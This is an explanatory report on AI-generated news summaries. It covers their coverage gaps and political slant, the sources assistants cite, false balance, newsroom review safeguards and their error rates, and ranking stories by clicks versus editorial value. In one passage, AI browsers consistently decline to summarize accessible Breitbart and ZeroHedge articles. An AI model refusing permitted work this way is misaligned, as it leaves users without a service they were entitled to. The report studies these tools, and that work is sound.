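Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on tweets, reviews, and court and debate transcripts. GPT-4 underrepresented reviews from at least one of the five star ratings in 74% of its summaries of Amazon reviews. This is a strict test, and summaries written by people also did badly. In one test, adding a definition of fairness to the prompt reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of unfair summaries only from 51% to 47%.

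None of those texts were news articles. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) therefore built DiverseSumm in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, a benchmark of 245 news stories with ten articles each. Every story comes with questions that the articles answer differently, and human raters checked how many of those answers each summary contained. GPT-4's summaries were 96% faithful but covered only 37% of the answers. GPT-4 could not take in all ten articles at once, so it worked from five sentences per article. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the full articles but covered only 36%. The models tended to use less from articles in the middle of the input.

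One remedy is to choose the content before writing. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model list each article's key points. They then picked a varied set with a determinantal point process, a statistical method that makes similar points unlikely to appear together, and had the model write the summary from that set. For two points with similarity s, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − s². This value is 0.19 for near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.96 for points with a similarity of 0.2, so the method would tend to pick the midwives' complaint over a second mention of the shortage.

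With this method, Claude 3 Sonnet's coverage of the DiverseSumm questions rose from 48% to 59%, and GPT-4o's rose from 55% to 58%. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's 37%, because a model did the scoring and counted questions instead of individual answers. All these models are now old, and current ones may cover much more.

### Do summaries lean left or right?

In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) used 20,344 articles on five divisive US issues and found a pro-Democratic tendency in the summaries of several well-known models. The tendency was strongest on gun control.

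The largest recent study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), found that summaries tend to be more neutral than the articles. It covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, generated in February and March 2026 with the summary buttons or default prompts in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. GPT-5.2 rated the political slant of each article and summary. About 31% of slanted articles got neutral summaries, while only 2.6% of neutral articles got slanted ones.

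The softening was uneven between the parties:

| Article's stance | Articles | Summaries with a more neutral stance |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 35% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33% |
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 23% |

Summaries lost praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats, and criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans. Both differences help the Democrats. The gap in praise was largest in Edge. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express some stances in ways that are easier to lose in a summary.

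These ratings measure slant and tone, not whose arguments the summary includes. A short text has little room for loaded language, so it can look neutral even if it gives only one side's case, and Summary A might well get a neutral rating.

Summaries toned down 56% of the articles that expressed anger. A calmer tone improves a sensational report but can also remove anger that is part of the news. For example, a neutral summary of a campaigner's opinion column would misrepresent it. To address this problem, *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) presents a method that preserves an article's moral framing, with little loss of quality in the paper's evaluations.

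Two smaller studies seem to contradict each other about the political center. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for faithful summaries of 1,000 US articles and found a drift towards the center. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the summaries, and for the five large commercial models its label matched the original article's label 41% to 44% of the time. But Gemini overused the label "center" for complete articles too, and its reported kappa of 0.205 implies that it labelled only about 47% of them correctly. Most of the apparent drift may therefore come from Gemini's labelling.

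In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models summarize groups of articles about the same event from left, center and right outlets. The summaries underrepresented the center and overrepresented partisan views. The two findings are compatible, since a model could soften each article and still draw mostly on the partisan ones when it combines several. However, this study used a classifier to label single sentences, many of which have no clear political leaning.

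Its tests of debiasing prompts are more useful to a newsroom. Prompts could change the overall balance, though the effect differed between models. They barely changed how closely the summaries matched the source's sentiment towards particular people and organizations, and the summaries named fewer of them. The largest model in a family was often not the fairest.

### Sources that never reach the summary

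DiverseSumm supplies all ten articles, but an assistant has to find its own and cannot report views from outlets it never retrieved. The browsers in the study by Xia and colleagues consistently declined to summarize pages from Breitbart and ZeroHedge, even though the articles were accessible, so the researchers had to drop both outlets.

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* for Hungary, published in August 2026, examines this earlier step. The center put 20 questions about Hungarian news and public life to the free versions of ten AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Google's AI Overviews. It asked each question in English and Hungarian, in thousands of wordings, and archived about 320,000 answers between June 2025 and April 2026. The percentages come from 400 of these answers, for which researchers recorded every source and whether the assistant used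 it, recommended it or warned against it.

No source dominated. EU institutions supplied the most citations (4.7%), followed by Reuters (3.7%), Wikipedia (2.7%) and Telex, the highest-placed Hungarian newsroom (2.4%). Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of the citations in answers to questions in Hungarian, but only 3.7% in answers to questions in English. A foreign correspondent who asks in English would therefore mostly get descriptions of Hungary from institutions and international media.

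The sources cited also varied by assistant. EU institutions and Reuters made up 31% of ChatGPT's citations. Mistral's assistant named 518 outlets, compared with ChatGPT's 138, but it linked to only 12% of the sources it named, while ChatGPT linked to all of its own. The pattern was different in Germany, which suggests that an assistant's use of sources in one country doesn't reliably predict its use of them in another. When a think tank put 675 queries to five systems there, ChatGPT relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries made more use of government and civil society sources, according to EU DisinfoLab.

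The assistants in Hungary also warned readers about certain outlets, nearly all of them aligned with Viktor Orbán's government, which lost power in April 2026. They warned most often about the public broadcaster. The center does not settle whether this pattern reflects Hungary's media or the models' assumptions. The assistants gave references for only 16% of their cautions, compared with 35% of their recommendations. Seven of the ten assistants advised caution about Index.hu, although it was the tenth most cited source overall.

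Each assistant had only 40 coded answers, so small differences between assistants may be due to chance. The center also did not judge whether the answers were balanced. An answer based on Reuters might report every Hungarian party's position, while one that cites ten Hungarian outlets might give only one view.

### Proportional, equal or weighted by evidence

A proportional summary suits a single report, because the reporter has already decided how much space each view deserves. It works less well for a group of articles. If eight of ten articles repeat an authority's press release, that authority gets about 80% of the summary, however weak its case.

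Giving each side equal space in a summary protects a side that gets little coverage, but someone has to decide how many sides there are and which qualify. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on viewpoints in news, warns against treating fringe or harmful positions as just another point on a spectrum.

On questions of fact, giving opposing views equal space can create false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting them as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. Its example is a passage that accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it.

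Suppose 20 independent studies have tested whether larger maternity units handle emergencies better, and 18 say yes. If each study has a 60% chance of being right, every "yes" multiplies the odds that larger units are better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every "no" divides them by 1.5. An undecided reader who learns of all 20 results should end up with odds of 1.5¹⁶, or about 657 to 1, in favor of larger units. If the reader instead sees only a summary that describes one study from each side, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

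*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) found a similar effect in a computer simulation of scientists, journalists and policy makers. The model was based on the Fairness Doctrine, a former US broadcasting policy. In each round, a journalist passed on one result in favor of each of two theories. On average, policy makers who received these pairs never ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who received two random results or all the evidence, and their beliefs were often much less accurate.

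But even overwhelming evidence for larger units would not settle whether the ward should close. A resident can accept that evidence and still think a local ward is worth the extra risk, or worry more about the drive. A summary can therefore reasonably give equal space to supporters and opponents of the closure, but not to the two sets of studies. Writing "The authority says 11 posts are vacant, but campaigners say seven" would also be false balance, because the authority's own records show seven.

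Weighting viewpoints by evidence requires someone to judge the evidence, and there may be little of it in a local dispute. Leaving that judgment to a model is risky. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not resort to false balance when users expressed doubts about established science. In some models, however, this resistance was accidental and did not carry over to other subjects or later turns of the conversation.

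### Summaries tailored to a reader's politics

An assistant that adapts to its users could give Summary A to a hospital manager and Summary B to a campaigner. Models can write summaries with a requested political slant. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for left-leaning summaries, Gemini classified 95% of Grok 4's and 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's as left-leaning. For right-leaning summaries, the figures were 83% and 61%.

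It is less clear whether assistants do this without being asked. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, who gave ChatGPT accounts invented political views, also asked for the news from a particular month. The selection varied greatly between accounts, but it also varied when they repeated the request from the same account, so the political views may not have caused the differences.

Summaries can be tailored without following the reader's opinions. Padmakumar and colleagues also adapted them to a reader's question, by multiplying the similarity of each pair of key points by the relevance of both points to the question. A woman without a car could then get more on transport, and the method would still favor variety among the relevant points. But a question can contain an opinion, and if someone asks why the authority is putting mothers in danger, the critics' points will probably seem more relevant.

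*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that AI interventions, such as rewording headlines, made readers more receptive to news from the other political side. In one experiment, conservatives rated original and reworded opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet. Language models simulating such readers overestimated the benefit, so publishers should test rewording on people.

Readers may see an article as biased even when it is balanced. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had about 180 Americans read articles that a model had rewritten to be balanced or one-sided, in neutral or extreme language. Balanced articles seemed more biased when their language was extreme, perhaps because readers noticed the strong words against their own side. The evidence is tentative, with about 45 people per version, but it suggests that a publisher could lose readers'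 trust by quoting the angriest statements from both sides.

None of these experiments gave people news summaries slanted towards their own politics and then measured what they knew or believed. Such a test could borrow from *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which separately varies whether a user states an identity, such as being conservative, and whether the user gives an opinion. Researchers could then list the points in each person's summary and see which ones disappear. In the meantime, a newspaper offering tailored summaries could require every version to include the same core points, such as the shortage, the pause in recruitment and the 50-minute drive, and vary only the order and the other details.

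## How do newsrooms check what a model writes?

Requiring every version of a summary to include the midwives' complaint only helps if someone checks that it does. A newsroom can put up to six safeguards between a model and its readers. For the three bullet points on the maternity ward, they would work roughly like this:

| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
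| Limits on source material | Facts from last year's closure plan | "Will close" instead of "may close" |
| Instructions | A fourth bullet point, or advice for expectant mothers | Any rule the model fails to follow |
| Automatic comparison with the article | "Will close" instead of "may close" | The absence of the midwives, unless a rule requires them |
| An editor's review | The absence of the midwives | A wrong number in a smooth sentence |
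| A label | Nothing, though it puts readers on their guard | Which sentence is wrong |
| Correction after publication | A mistake that someone reports | Mistakes nobody notices, and readers who do not come back |

### Checks that need no editor

If the model works only from the newspaper's own article, it cannot retrieve the wrong document, though it can still misread the right one. A fixed source also makes quotations easy to check. In 2026, *The New York Times* attributed words to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that he had not said (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*, a running list of mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette). An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The newspaper wrote in a note, reprinted in CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".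 If the tool had worked from a transcript, ordinary software could have searched the transcript for the quoted words and found them missing.

Because a model may not follow its instructions, some newsrooms also check its drafts automatically. According to Futurism, an AI tool at the US political news site Politico used the terms "illegal immigrant" and "criminal migrants", which the site's editorial standards do not allow. A list of banned phrases would have caught both terms, but not the quotations that the tool invented.

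Other errors need different checks. According to the newsletter News Machines, the editor-in-chief of VG, Norway's largest newspaper, showed fellow newsroom leaders a set of mistakes made by its AI product VGX. Code could probably detect a story written in a mixture of Norwegian and Swedish, or a summary that included the system's internal reasoning. A second model might catch a story that described the Swedish king as Norway's head of state. But VGX also treated news about a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news, an error of judgment that comparing the text with its source would not reveal.

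VG already uses a second model to check the first in another system, which suggests headlines, search terms and other details for its articles. In October 2026, the checking model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system, according to Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. This is not the first model's error rate, because the checking model can reject good drafts and accept bad ones.

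### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025, *The Washington Post* launched Your Personal Podcast, an audio briefing that software assembles for each listener based on the articles they have read. Listeners can also change the topics and choose the computer-generated hosts. Michigan Public's *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?* (2025) reports that one language model turns an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the finished episode. Bailey Kattleman, the newspaper's head of product and design, said that everything in the podcast is based on the *Post*'s own journalism. In describing the process, Kattleman did not mention an editor reading the script before the listener hears it.

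Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch, staff had found invented and misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. These serious errors occurred even though the system used only the newspaper's articles and a second model checked every script.

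The company had known about the problem before the launch. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, describes internal tests in which staff rated scripts as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The company wanted as complete a list of issues as possible and told testers to fail a script if they were in doubt, so these figures probably overstate how many scripts were unfit to publish. But even if half the failures were overcautious, at least a third of the scripts were unfit. The internal review also concluded that further small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk".

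The product review team recommended releasing the podcast anyway. It planned to work with the newsroom to fix the remaining issues and to label the tool as a work in progress that could make errors. A spokesperson said that digital products normally go through a public test phase and launch fully only if they "prove to be successful for the customer". The company also had commercial reasons. Kattleman hoped to appeal to younger listeners on the go, and a product manager at a rival news organization told Tani that users often ask for personalization. The *Post* planned to keep publishing the podcasts despite its journalists' objections, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*.

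Releasing an unfinished product makes sense if users can notice its faults, as they would a broken button. But listeners cannot tell from listening that a quotation is invented. They may like a podcast that misquotes people every day, so its popularity is a poor test of its accuracy.

### A person on every story

The Norwegian newsrooms that Trattner describes use AI on more than 200 stories a day, and a person checks the result every time. Most of these stories, about 200, are VG articles, for which AI suggests headlines and other details but doesn't write a summary. A journalist checks the suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

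*Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily, does use AI for summaries. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it first, then an editor. The newspaper's development editor estimated how long each step takes:

| Step | Estimated time per story |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
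| Reporter checks the AI version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks the AI version | 1 to 2 minutes |

By these estimates, each reporter saves one to five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day across the newsroom. The saving is smaller if an editor reads the model's version but would not have read one written by a reporter. In the worst case, the two checks take four minutes, when writing the text would have taken three.

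The development editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary leaves out what the reporter considers the main point. The problem is "almost never" a hallucination. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries. But nobody measured any of this, and the estimates can include only errors that someone noticed. Trattner discloses that *Bergens Tidende* and Schibsted Media, which owns VG, help fund the research center Trattner directs.

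An AI specialist at Schibsted told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. Trattner thinks both people could be right, because summarizing one finished article is a narrow task and the checker already knows the material. Office workers, by contrast, often have to check AI work on subjects they don't know. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. However, the survey covered different tasks and relied on self-reports.

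The reporter who attended the meeting about the maternity ward would see at once that "will close" is wrong. A night editor who was not there would first have to spend about four minutes reading the 900-word article, and would still not know whether the article left anything out.

*Fjell-Ljom*, a small newspaper in Røros, has tried AI on hundreds of stories. Its editor, Vold (2026), similarly argues in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test") that a good model is not enough and that the newsroom has to control the workflow around it.

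### Errors that reviewers missed

Reporters who know a story can still miss errors in a model's version of it. McClatchy, a US newspaper chain, has a tool that rewrites its journalists' stories for different audiences. In April 2026, its *Sacramento Bee* used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against a politician. According to CJR, one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, and the reporters who had worked on the original story missed the mistake when they reviewed the new version. McClatchy disputes this account. It says its journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later changed a sentence because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

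If CJR is right, the length and complexity of the story may explain the difference from *Bergens Tidende*. A short version makes a few claims, all of which the reporter has just written down. An article with four anonymous witnesses contains many similar statements, and the reporter may miss an incorrect sentence because they remember who said what and read it that way.

Fluent text makes such mistakes harder to spot. The tech news site CNET published 77 short financial explainers written with an AI tool and, in January 2023, had to correct 41 of them. CNET's then editor-in-chief, quoted by Tobitt, said editors had written the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication. A full audit, begun only after one story was criticized for factual errors, found that a small number of stories needed substantial correction. Others had minor problems, such as transposed numbers or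 incomplete company names. A sentence with two transposed digits reads as well as the correct one, so an editor who is improving the prose has no reason to stop there. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but an editor still has to look up a number to know it is right.

The Daily Beast, a US news site, had strict rules when it experimented with AI-written "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Its code on AI requires journalists to request each use of AI and take part in every step until publication. The site must train them first, fact-check the result rigorously and disclose the use of AI to readers. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that an error still got through. The code does not specify who should check a summary, what to compare it with or how long to spend on it, so an editor could believe they had complied whether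 they read the summary once for sense or traced every claim to its source.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a review took place. *The Baltimore Sun* published two articles that it labelled as AI-generated and said it had reviewed. According to The Objective's *When The Baltimore Sun can’t get journalists to lower their standards*, one of them twice called Donald Trump the "former president" in 2026, which the newspaper's union took as a sign that nobody had checked it properly.

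Some newsrooms separate reporting from checking. Cleveland.com has hired an "AI rewrite specialist" who uses a chatbot to turn reporters' material into articles and then fact-checks them. Its editor hopes this will give reporters more time to gather information, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). But unless the reporter also reads the article, the newsroom loses the advantage that makes checking so quick at *Bergens Tidende*.

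### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose a newsroom publishes 200 AI summaries a day and 2% of the drafts, or four, contain an error. A reviewer who catches three of the four still lets through about 365 faulty summaries a year. At two minutes per summary, the review takes six hours and 40 minutes a day, or more than two hours for each error caught.

An automatic check before the review can reduce the number further. If N is the number of summaries, e the share with an error, a the share of errors that the automatic check catches and h the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches, then the number of faulty summaries published is

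N · e · (1 − a) · (1 − h)

If the automatic check catches half of the errors, the newsroom publishes 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 faulty summaries a day, or one every two days. This assumes the reviewer catches the same share of the errors that remain. If the check catches only obvious errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway, the newsroom still publishes one faulty summary a day.

The reviewer may also become less careful. The automatic check reduces the share of drafts that contain an error from one in 50 to about one in 100, and someone who has just read 99 correct summaries in a row may start to skim. If the reviewer now catches only half of the remaining errors, the newsroom is back to one faulty summary a day, the same as without the check. Researchers call this tendency to trust a machine's output too readily "automation bias".

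Media managers are reconsidering how much they can rely on human review. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, 20 of them explain how they are changing their workflows as that review comes under pressure.

### When every reader gets a different text

One person can just about review 200 summaries in a day. If a local newspaper produced a separate summary for each of 20,000 readers, reviewing them would take 667 hours, or a full working day for 83 people. When an assistant answers readers' questions, editors have no time to review the answers before readers see them.

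As an alternative, an editor could check a random sample of 200 of the 20,000 summaries, which takes a single day. If 2% contain an error, the sample will include about four faulty summaries, and the other 396 will reach readers unchecked. Sampling therefore prevents very few errors, and it measures the error rate only roughly, since four errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%. It works better for detecting a recurring fault. If the same mistake affects 1% of all summaries, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one example. The newsroom can also check more summaries on subjects where errors do the most harm, such as court cases and elections.

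The *Post*'s internal tests were a form of sampling, and the results were a clear warning. Sampling protects readers only if the newsroom is prepared to stop a release over bad results, so it should decide beforehand what failure rate it will accept.

The other option is to personalize only the selection. Suppose the model writes short, long and more detailed background versions of each of the day's 40 stories. An editor can approve all 120 texts in four hours. Software then picks five stories for each reader and one version of each, which allows about 160 million different briefings in which an editor has checked every sentence. If the authority extends the consultation, the editor updates the three versions of that story and every later briefing is correct.

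Approved components would probably suit the *Post*'s podcast, because its listeners mainly choose topics, lengths and hosts. They would not work for the follow-up questions that the company planned to add. Even with approved components, the software might leave out the ward story, or place it straight after a report on a baby's death in another hospital, which would make the authority's case seem stronger than it is.

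### Labels and corrections

A note in the *Post*'s app advises listeners to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its source material. This asks listeners to do the work that the newspaper did not do, and people who listen while driving or running are unlikely to stop and read the articles. A label is more useful if it states what actually happened, for example that a model wrote the summary and the reporter checked it. (Editorial review can also affect whether the law requires a label at all.)

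Corrections matter more when fewer people check the text before publication, but newsrooms have sometimes treated errors in AI text less strictly than other errors. The *Sacramento Bee* removed the disputed sentence without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of its owner's policy. Futurism reports that Politico also took down errors in its AI summaries without a written correction from an editor. The *Post*'s union asked why its members should support technology "held to a different, lower standard".

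Politico's union won its case in November 2025, when an arbitrator ruled that the live summaries and a tool that wrote policy reports for subscribers both violated the staff's contract, according to UCWGA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*. The company will shut down the report tool and will not revive the summaries. The ruling enforced a clause in a labor contract, so it does not help newsrooms without a similar clause.

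Personalized text is especially difficult to correct. A newspaper can add a note to an article that everyone reads at the same address, but a listener who hears an invented quotation in a personalized episode gets a new episode the next day. To send that listener a correction, the publisher has to store every version, record who received it and search all the versions for the same mistake. Someone also has to notice the error first, which is less likely when only one person heard that version.

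Emailed summaries have a similar problem, because the publisher cannot take them back. The media news site Mediaite suspended the writer of a newsletter that summarized other newsletters after the newsletter ran fake quotations attributed to other outlets, according to Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors*. The writer said AI played only a limited part in the work.

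### What newsrooms seldom measure

There is little research on how newsrooms should evaluate their AI tools. In October 2026, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organization, published a review of it, *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026). Dungee finds that researchers have studied how journalists use AI far more than how to evaluate it, and that their work does not cover the business side of journalism, including revenue. The review therefore also draws on other fields, where most evaluations start with a tool's outputs because examining its inner workings is practically impossible.

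CNTI's executive director writes in a note to the review that early evaluations in news mostly aimed for complete accuracy in published text. Newsrooms now use AI for many other tasks, and no single set of criteria suits them all.

Many journalists rely on "vibe-based" tests of models, but an AI specialist quoted by CJR warns that these tests show only which style the journalists prefer, not which model is more accurate. Another CJR article points out that the published benchmarks AI companies use also rarely measure what matters in a newsroom.

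Even the most experienced organizations lack basic figures. None of the three that Trattner asked had measured how long checking takes. CNTI's director says research is needed on how well human review and correction methods work, and on how to adjust evaluations when models change. The calculation above is based on the assumption that a reviewer catches three quarters of errors, but few newsrooms could say what their own rate is.

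Newsrooms could estimate how many errors their editors miss by having two editors separately check the same summaries. For example, suppose one editor finds 12 errors in 500 summaries and the other finds 10, with eight in common. The first editor caught eight of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. The estimated total is then 12 / 0.8 = 15 errors, one more than the 14 the editors found between them. If both tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as a missing viewpoint, the true total is higher. A newsroom can test for this by planting known errors of that kind in a few drafts, counting how many the editors find, and removing the rest before publication.

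## What happens when editorial values and engagement metrics conflict?

Careful checking costs a newsroom time. Placing the ward story above a transfer rumour may also cost it clicks, and clicks bring in money.

### Why clicks stand in for being informed

Suppose the local newspaper wants its app to inform people about the consultation. It cannot observe whether a reader has understood that the ward may close. A survey might bring in a few hundred answers several weeks later, whereas the app automatically records thousands of clicks within hours. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) reports that software at the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* (FD) trained a new recommender every night on the previous seven days of clicks. A system trained like this learns what people click, which may not match what they need.

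Clicks partly reflect an article's usefulness, because people often click on stories that matter to them. But suppose an article's appeal is the sum of its usefulness V and other attractions U, such as celebrity or outrage. If V and U are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an article whose appeal is four points above average will typically be only two points above average in usefulness. The other two points come from U, and a recommender that ranks by appeal gives both equal weight.

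In *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news* (Gartry, 2024), Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, warns that if a platform aims only for clicks, public-interest stories will probably lose out to more popular ones. He says developers need to think harder about the "reward function", the quantity that training maximizes. That is difficult when the data captures little of the goal. In Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news*, Carina Tenor, who wrote a doctoral thesis on metrics in Swedish newsrooms, compares journalists to nurses and teachers, whose professional ideals do not always show up in measurable data.

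### What the weight decides

The newspaper can give each story an editorial score as well as a click score and rank by a blend of the two:

(1 − w) · click score + w · editorial score

Story A, the transfer rumour, has a click score of 1.0 and an editorial score of 0.2. Story B, on the ward consultation, has 0.5 and 0.9.

| Editorial weight w | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
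| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

B ranks higher when w exceeds 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. In general, a full point of editorial score is worth w/(1 − w) points of click score. If a click score of 1.0 means 100 clicks per 1,000 displays, a newsroom that sets w at 0.2 gives up at most 25 of those clicks for a full point of editorial score. At 0.5, the limit is 100.

The same weight can have different effects if the scores use different scales. If the software uses raw click probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 instead of 1.0 and 0.5, B leads once w exceeds 0.07. So a publisher discloses very little by announcing that its ranking is based "30% on editorial values." When editors compare sample front pages at different weights, they also need to see how many clicks they are likely to lose with each change.

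Giving weight to editorial value reduces engagement only when the most valuable stories are not also the most popular. The size of the loss depends on how often the editorial and engagement scores rank stories differently, which only tests with real readers can establish.

### A mild test at a Dutch newspaper

In late 2019, Lu and colleagues tested a blended score on FD's website for ten days. They randomly assigned 1,108 long-term readers, all volunteers, to either the ordinary recommender or one that gave equal weight to the predicted click and the article's recency. In discussions, the newspaper's journalists, developers and data scientists had identified fresh news as an important value. The table shows how well each ranking matched what readers clicked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

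| Where recommendations appeared | Ordinary ranking | Ranking with recency |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page box with articles from the last 24 hours | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Front-page list of older articles the reader had missed | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| Separate page with all recommendations | 0.498 | 0.474 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the lists did become fresher. Lu and colleagues conclude that a newspaper can build in an editorial value without losing accuracy, and that serving several interests at once need not involve a trade-off.

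But most readers like their news fresh, so recency hardly conflicts with clicks in the first place. The recency score also lost most of its influence during the test. Its formula was

1 − 1 / (1 + log(1 + h))

where h is the number of hours between the start of the test and the article's publication. With natural logarithms, an article published 25 hours into the test scored 0.36 more than one published after a single hour. By the tenth day, being a day newer was worth less than 0.003. The click prediction must have decided nearly everything by then, despite the nominal 50/50 split.

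FD kept the test cautious because it did not want to show readers poor rankings, and because measuring diversity would have meant comparing all the candidate articles with each other, which would have slowed down the page. The result is encouraging for publishers that want fresher recommendations, but it offers little evidence about what would happen if FD put a dull but important story about pension law above a popular one.

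### Editors against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, which compared the clicks won by editors' choices and an algorithm's choices on a German news site. The site has over 20 million visitors a month, no paywall and a business based mainly on advertising. On each visit from December 2017 to May 2018, software randomly either kept the editors' choice in fourth place on the homepage or let an algorithm replace it with an article from the category that the reader was most likely to click. The algorithm could choose only from the roughly 80 articles that editors had already put on the homepage, and it did not change the top three.

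In comparisons of visits by the same reader, the algorithm raised clicks on the fourth position by about 4%. Across all visits, without that adjustment, it did 1.1% worse than the editors because many visitors had left too little data. Editors did better for people with up to three earlier visits, but the algorithm did 18.5% better for those with 50. Editors also did better on days with surprising news. For one week, a programming error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data on individual readers, and it fell behind the editors.

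The fourth place received only 0.027 clicks per visit, so a 4% gain amounts to one extra click in about 900 visits. A site of this size can still earn money from that, and the whole homepage could gain more clicks than one place. In the later journal version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editors and software could increase clicks by up to 13%.

The editors also wanted clicks, so these figures do not show how much traffic a newsroom would lose by putting editorial values first. Staff watched the traffic figures closely, and Claussen and colleagues found that the categories editors favored on the homepage were largely the ones readers clicked. The experiment mostly compares two ways of getting clicks. An editor who led with the maternity ward story regardless of traffic might lose far more than 4%.

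The algorithm also concentrated individual readers' clicks on fewer categories, which the click figures don't show. This effect grew as readers kept visiting and was stronger among people whose reading was already narrow. At FD, by contrast, 115 readers read articles from a wider range of sections in the month after the newspaper introduced its recommender than in the month before. That study had no control group, so a change in the news itself could explain the difference, which makes the German experiment better evidence on this point.

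### Do subscribers stay?

Clicks matter less to a newspaper that depends on subscriptions, but there is much less evidence on subscriptions. A test at Google News comes closest to measuring loyalty among the live tests that Holzleitner and colleagues review. A new recommender raised clicks on recommended articles by 30% but did not raise total clicks on the homepage, so the recommendations apparently drew readers from other parts of the page. However, readers came back 14% more often, a benefit that total clicks did not capture.

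A test on Japan's most popular news app is more relevant to editors. Its developers used expert judgments and simple rules to sort articles by quality, and found that low-quality articles often attracted many clicks from people who didn't read to the end. Restricting recommendations to high-quality articles increased both clicks and sales from the advertisements shown among them. This is the best evidence in the review that better journalism can earn more money. But high-quality articles can include well-made recipes, so the result may not apply to important but unpopular stories.

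At *Aftenposten*, readers of the personalized page also spent longer on the articles they opened. That makes it less likely that the extra interest was only in the headlines.

Some publishers give each goal its own space instead of combining them in a single score. At the Norwegian newspaper VG, editors usually reserve the first three rows of the front page for free, important news. Further down, an algorithm picks paywalled sport, celebrity and lifestyle articles by how likely they are to make a reader subscribe. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, in *Empowering Editors*, analyzed the front page's records for June 2023 and found that readers clicked 3% of the paywalled articles chosen by the algorithm and 2% of those chosen by editors. They warn that a higher click rate does not necessarily mean more profit. The comparison was also not randomized, and editors sometimes had first pick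 of the popular stories.

Canada's *Globe and Mail* automated nearly all of its homepage, using a score that included how well an article won new subscribers and kept existing ones. Editors still fill the top three places. Sonali Verma, who led this work, told Gartry that the newspaper wants all of Canada to know the three most important stories, whether or not readers like them.

None of these accounts includes a randomized test of whether giving editorial values more weight affects how many subscribers cancel. Such a test has to be large. If 2% of subscribers cancel in a month, a newspaper would need roughly 75,000 people in each group to reliably detect a fall to 1.8%. The whole *Aftenposten* experiment had about 58,000 participants. Smaller publishers would have to run the test for many months or pool their results, so they understandably go back to counting clicks.

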